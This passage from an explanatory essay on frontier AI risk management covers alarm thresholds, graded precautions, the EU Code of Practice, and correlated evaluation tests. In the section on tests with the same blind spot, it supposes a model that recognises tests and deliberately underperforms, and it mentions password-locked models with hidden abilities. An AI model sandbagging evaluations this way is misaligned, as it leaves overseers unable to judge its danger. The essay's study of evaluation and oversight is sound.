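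Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting limits this way. A company can express the dangers from biology and from hacking in the same units, so it is less likely to unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

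Koessler and colleagues mainly object that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and how. A strict limit also rewards a company for producing a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

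Suppose society will accept an average of one extra attack per 1,000 years because of a certain model. If 20 people a year try to use it for such an attack and safeguards stop 18 of them, the model can raise the chance of success of each of the other two by at most 0.05 percentage points (0.001 / 2) without exceeding the accepted risk. If 200 people tried and safeguards stopped the same share, the limit would be a tenth of that.

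No trial of ordinary size could measure such a small effect. Even if nobody could succeed without the model, a trial would need about 6,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and the 2025 laboratory trial of novices had 153. Developers therefore have to set the capability threshold on something easier to measure, such as the steps that lead up to an attack, and use a chain of estimates to connect those steps to the harm. The chain is uncertain, but a company that sets a threshold without it is still accepting some level of risk, and nobody knows what that level is.

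### Alarms of different sizes

So far the developer has had only one alarm, which is either on or off. In practice it can choose among precautions with very different costs. Each has its own F and M, and so its own cutoff. In this invented example, each row counts only what the precaution adds to those above it:

| Precaution | Cost if unnecessary (F) | Cost of omitting it if the danger is real (M) | Cutoff |
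|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring and more tests | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Restricted access to the risky ability | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |
| Delayed release | 60 | 500 | 11% |
| Halt to development | 400 | 600 | 40% |

If a model passes the weaker test (p = 3.6%), it needs monitoring and restricted access. If it passes the stronger test (p = 1.2%), it needs only monitoring. If the weaker test flags it (p = 44%), that justifies all four precautions. OpenAI's response to its doubts about Astra was similarly graded. It added monitoring and isolation before it had an answer, and stopped only some of the work.

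Graded responses reduce the harm from a wrong estimate. A developer that thinks p is 3% when it is really 5% still takes the right precautions. Graded responses also make it easier to raise the alarm early, because the first step takes little effort. But developers may take easy steps in place of more demanding ones. Bova and colleagues warn that staff close to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and work on justifying the dismissal. A developer can guard against this by publishing, before the test, which results will lead to which precautions.

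Many older industries use a three-part version, in which a risk above an upper limit is unacceptable and a risk below a lower limit needs no further reduction. Between the limits, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Britain's two nuclear limits define such a middle zone. Unlike the alarm rule, this version does not count a high F as a reason to go ahead when the risk is above the upper limit.

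The European Commission's chapter also combines levels with graded responses. For each of the main severe risks, a company that signs the code defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must act before proceeding. It may add safeguards, restrict access, hold back the release, or withdraw a model already on the market.

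The chapter's safety margin has to allow for later improvements, weak elicitation, and safeguards that fail, for example because users get round them. The formula for the alert threshold already covers the first two. A safeguard failure doesn't make the model more capable, so it belongs in the estimate of risk. In the example with 20 would-be attackers, if safeguards stopped 16 instead of 18, four attackers would get through instead of two, and the acceptable uplift would fall by half.

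The chapter leaves the size of the margin open, which is reasonable when growth rates and elicitation differ so much between risks. But it requires companies to tell the EU's AI Office what margin they used and under what foreseeable conditions their justification would no longer hold. A company could meet this requirement by reporting its values for d, t and the elicitation allowance, and the office could then check whether the margin was still large enough six months later. The rules behind the code took effect in August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them. The public may never see these justifications, though AI Office staff may read them.

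### Probabilities nobody can look up

The inputs to this calculation are guesses. Nobody has a list of 1,000 similar models with a record of which were dangerous, so the 10% at the start of the calculation is a judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI to the speed of technical change. Experts who disagree about the science will put different numbers into the formula, and the result may look more precise than it is.

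One reply is to try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. The next table shows p after a model passes the test, for three starting probabilities and the two catch rates. The number in brackets is how many times worse a missed alarm must be than a false alarm to justify keeping the alarm.

| Probability before the test | Test catches 70% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% (57) | 0.6% (171) |
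| 10% | 3.6% (27) | 1.2% (81) |
| 20% | 7.7% (12) | 2.7% (36) |

Someone who thinks a missed alarm is at least 200 times worse than a false one should keep the alarm on in all six cases, and someone who thinks it is less than ten times worse should lift it in all six. Neither needs to know the exact probability. At 50 times worse, the alarm should stay on in three cases and be lifted in the other three, so the people involved need to argue about the probability.

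When the decision does depend on the guesses, the developer can take precautions that make sense across the whole range, usually cheap and reversible ones, and can also try to narrow the range. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to keep a larger margin the more serious and irreversible the harm is. This means acting on the pessimistic end of the range for an epidemic but not for a minor fraud. A developer could still choose its range to get the answer it wants, so the range is useful only if the developer commits to it before seeing the result.

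Very large values of M cause a different problem. If a missed alarm were 10,000 times worse than a false one, a test would have to catch more than 99.9% of dangerous models before a pass could lift the alarm. No evaluator could demonstrate that, so the alarm would be permanent however much testing was done. A permanent alarm can be right for a safeguard that imposes little burden, such as a filter on questions about a few pathogens. When the burden is heavy, it is a reason to recheck whether M includes only the harm that this safeguard would prevent, and whether F includes years of lost benefits.

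### Tests with the same blind spot

Developers often list many tests that a model has passed, but these tests may not be independent. If two tests are independent and each catches 70% of dangerous models, passing both lowers p from 10% to 1.2%, the same as passing one test that catches 90%.

But suppose both teams use the same scaffold, and the first test missed the 30 dangerous models because the scaffold lacked a tool they needed. The second test may then catch only six of them. p would fall only to 3.2%, which is still high enough to raise the alarm after two passes. If the model recognises both tests and deliberately underperforms, even a tenth pass may add almost no evidence that it is safe.

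Testers can choose methods that would fail for different reasons. One team might fine-tune the model, another might give it to experts with their own tools, and a third could look for the ability in records of ordinary use. Testers can also try all the methods on password-locked models and count the hidden abilities that no method finds. That count is more useful than any single method's detection rate.

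### Who pays for each mistake

F, the total loss from a false alarm, and M, the total loss from a missed alarm, often fall on different people. The company that makes the decision bears much of F through lost sales and delays, while the public bears most of M.

Suppose M is 50 times F for society as a whole, but the company would bear all of F and only 5% of M. For the company, M is then 2.5 times F, and the cutoff rises from 2% to 29%. If p were 3.6%, the company would correctly conclude from its own costs that it had no reason to act. Fines and liability for harm can bring the company's M closer to society's. A regulator can also set the ratio or the cutoff directly.

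Competition distorts M in a similar way. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company may reason that its own restraint would prevent little harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' policies measure risk relative to competitors, and think this could weaken standards across the industry over time. A rule that applied to every company would avoid the problem, because M would then include the harm all the companies could prevent together.

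The harm from a false alarm is also uneven, since restrictions on hacking tools mostly burden defenders. A total doesn't show who is harmed, but a regulator can add conditions for particular groups. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter limits on the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about how to weigh deaths against the benefits of a new medicine, or a small chance of a disaster against delays that are certain. Reasonable authorities already set very different limits on risk, depending on the country and industry. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, under Swiss rules on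 fixed installations and tunnels.

Some authorities also count one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. Under Dutch nuclear rules, an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times less likely. An official who shares this view would use a much larger M for a pandemic than the expected number of deaths alone would justify.

Calculation can't settle such choices, but companies already make them whenever they release a model. Koessler and colleagues consider it more legitimate for regulators to decide, since the harm falls largely on people outside the company and regulators have better incentives to protect them. Regulators would need enough expertise to check a company's estimates, and perhaps to produce their own. Until regulators set limits, a company can at least publish the ratio of M to F that its decisions imply, so that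 outsiders can say whether they agree with it. For example, a company that lifts an alarm when p is 5% is treating a missed alarm as at most 19 times as bad as a false one.

### When another test is worth its delay

After a model passes the weaker test, p is 3.6% and the alarm is on. The developer could keep the safeguards, which are probably unnecessary, or pay for another test. That test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision.

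Suppose the new test is independent of the old one and also catches 70% of dangerous models. If the developer keeps the alarm on without testing, its expected cost is 0.96F, because the alarm has a 96% chance of being false. If it tests, the model has an 88% chance of passing, in which case the developer lifts the alarm and accepts a 1.2% chance that the danger is real. Counting both results, the expected cost falls to 0.63F, so the test is worth up to a third of F. If a false alarm would cost $30 million, the developer should be willing to spend about $10 million on the test, including the cost of keeping the safeguards on while it runs.

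If the new test shares the old one's blind spot, and so catches only a fifth of the dangerous models the old one missed, a pass leaves p at 3.2%. The alarm is warranted whatever the result, so the test can't change this decision, and the developer would do better to spend the money on a different method.

A test is also less useful when the probability is far from the cutoff. After a failure has raised p to 44%, one independent pass lowers it to 21%, still ten times the 2% cutoff. With graded precautions, the same test could be worth running, because 21% is low enough to end the halt to development in the earlier example, but not low enough to end the delay to the release.

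The safeguards should normally stay on during the test, since removing them would expose the public to the danger before the result arrives. Results also go out of date while a study runs. If the capability doubles every four months, a four-month study describes a system half as capable as the newest one, and the developer has to subtract that growth from whatever margin the study provides. Slow studies, such as laboratory trials with people, are therefore most useful when the result is close to a cutoff and the developer can keep the model unchanged. In other cases, under the European Commission's chapter, companies run quick automated tests throughout a model's life and move to a deeper assessment when the results warrant it.
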